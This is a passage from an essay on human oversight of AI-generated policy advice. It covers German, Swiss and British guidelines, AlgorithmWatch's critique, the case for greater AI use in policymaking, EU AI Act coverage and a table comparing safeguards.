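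The German guidelines are more explicit about degrees of oversight. The BMDS tells agencies to judge the right amount case by case and to increase it with the risk. In some cases, officials may need to trace and assess every result and all the factors behind it. At the least, they must be able to switch the system off at any time. This is useful for software that runs cranes, but it doesn't reverse a ports plan that the minister has already adopted. The BMDS also tells agencies to preserve the expertise their work requires and to train staff to check outputs regularly.

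Switzerland's federal competence network for AI says officials "must be able to justify at all times any decisions" they base on generative AI. This is the most demanding of the three rules because a signature cannot satisfy it, though a justification that a model wrote afterward might. The rule would be stronger if officials had to answer questions without AI and explain why they rejected other options.

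AlgorithmWatch criticizes official texts for treating oversight as "a principle to affirm rather than a practice to specify". Its review covers guidance from Britain, Germany, Switzerland and several European Union bodies. It calls the Swiss rule promising but wants concrete proposals for applying it. Someone who skims a draft and approves it is technically "in the loop". British reviewers are supposed to validate AI outputs, but the Playbook assumes they can tell what the AI contributed. The criticism is fair, though the British and German texts cover everything from chatbots to image recognition and could hardly explain how to check something as specific as a shortlist of ports.

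AlgorithmWatch is working on three principles of its own:

- Officials should treat every AI output as a first draft that reflects choices they did not make.
- They must show how they challenged or accepted those choices.
- Their organization should treat learning about AI as a joint exercise in which staff record and discuss their experiences.

The second principle would help the ports plan most, because the analyst would have to explain why she accepted a list of eight options. But people can't challenge a choice they don't notice, and a busy analyst could write the same two sentences about every memo. AlgorithmWatch calls the principles tentative and has not yet worked out how to apply them. It expects some officials to object that safeguards slow them down, and replies that such friction is an integral part of democracy.

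### The case for using AI more

Safeguards can also cause harm by keeping officials from using a tool that would improve a bad process. Laura Gilbert, who used to direct the British government's Incubator for AI, writes in *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026) that she more than once watched "four blokes from the same school" make a policy overnight in Downing Street for announcement the next morning. She thinks that when policies fail, it is nearly always because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws, especially questions to the people who have to carry them out.

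Her main example is the £3.7 billion probation reform that began in 2014. The justice ministry gave 21 private companies contracts that paid by results, without a pilot. Data on reoffending take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. Slightly fewer offenders reoffended, but those who did committed 22% more offenses each, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

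Gilbert also describes a 2022 order that prison staff stop calling prisoners "residents". She found no polling to show that the public had a view on the word. But decades of research had examined how labels affect people leaving prison, although none of it showed that this word reduces reoffending. A model could have found and summarized that research before the order went out.

In *How to cut through the AI hype and build real solutions*, Rutkowska reports from an interview with Gilbert, who advises starting with the problem rather than the technology when using AI. On the podcast AI Pioneers, Gilbert describes how the Incubator built trust by sharing its code, evaluations and failures. For the ports plan, this might mean having a model list the ways the plan could fail and taking the list to the people who run the docks. If the exercise turned up nothing useful, the ministry would publish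 that too.

The comparison with four men in a room is a good argument against judging AI by an ideal that ministries rarely meet. The probation case is weaker support for using AI. Probation staff objected to the reform, and a parliamentary committee warned in 2016 that the payment model could not work. The ministry had heard the objections and went ahead, so another objection from an AI might have changed nothing. A minister in a hurry could also have asked the AI for the best arguments in favor of the reform.

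British departments have begun to try such tools on live policy questions. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots of the innovation charity Nesta's program for finding and summarizing evidence, which had 40 users at the health department. The team collected usage data and comments and interviewed some users. This evidence can show whether officials find the program useful, but not whether it led them to better options.

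### What binding law covers

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems. These duties include risk management, logging and human oversight, according to a question that members of the German parliament put to the government (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). High-risk uses include hiring, policing and access to public benefits, but not general advice to a minister about ports or to a board about which market to enter. If the same board used AI to decide which dockworkers to dismiss, the system would probably count as high-risk. The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it does not cover much of the advice that defense ministries receive.

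Even the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Other rules apply to AI advice only in limited cases. The AI Act requires a label on some AI-written text about matters of public interest, but the German government told parliament that text usually needs no label once a person has checked it. A private memo to a minister needs no label because it isn't published. European data protection law gives people a right to a human decision in some cases, but these concern individuals, such as welfare claimants, not a country's choice of port. The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation might apply if a contractor secretly programmed the ministry's assistant to favor one port, but probably not if the model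 favored large ports because of its training text.

Under the original Article 4, the Act's staff-training duty applies whatever the level of risk. Organizations that provide or use AI must take measures to ensure that their staff know enough about it. AlgorithmWatch warned that the Omnibus, as the European Commission proposed it, might remove this duty from organizations and instead have the Commission and member states promote AI literacy in general. A proposal can change before adoption, so an organization should check the final wording of Article 4 before it cuts its training.

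German agencies were still training staff when the amendment took effect. According to a list the government gave the Bundestag in July, the economics ministry requires employees to take a two-hour course with five tests before they may use the federal AI platform. Two hours may be enough to teach officials that models invent references, but not to teach them enough about ports to notice a missing rail link.

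### The safeguards compared

In the table, "tested" means that researchers measured how the safeguard affects people's judgments or models' answers, not that it led to a better strategy.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Result so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking several models and pooling answers | Tested on strategic tasks | Rankings closer to those of experts, but shared errors remain | Time to compare answers |
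| Reversing the order of options | Tested on strategic tasks | Reveals order effects in some models | Very little |
| Arguing the opposite case | Tested on strategic tasks | Little change in recommendations, and some models don't comply | Two fluent cases to judge |
| Testing models before purchase | Tested on strategic tasks | Reveals differences between models | Experts' time, again after each update |
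| Discussion among peers | Tested only on other tasks | Better forecasts of one share price | Several people's time |
| Warnings and labels | Tested only on other tasks | Warnings usually have no effect | Possible distrust of good advice |
| Rewards for catching errors | Tested only on other tasks | With instant feedback, people reject about twice as many wrong answers | Planting and removing errors |
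| Writing down a human view first | Untested | Unknown | A few hours per plan, some stubbornness |
| Keeping prompts and rejected options | Untested | Unknown | Paperwork, and staff may switch to their own phones |
| Reserving goals and final rankings for people | Untested | Unknown | Worse choices where the model is more accurate |
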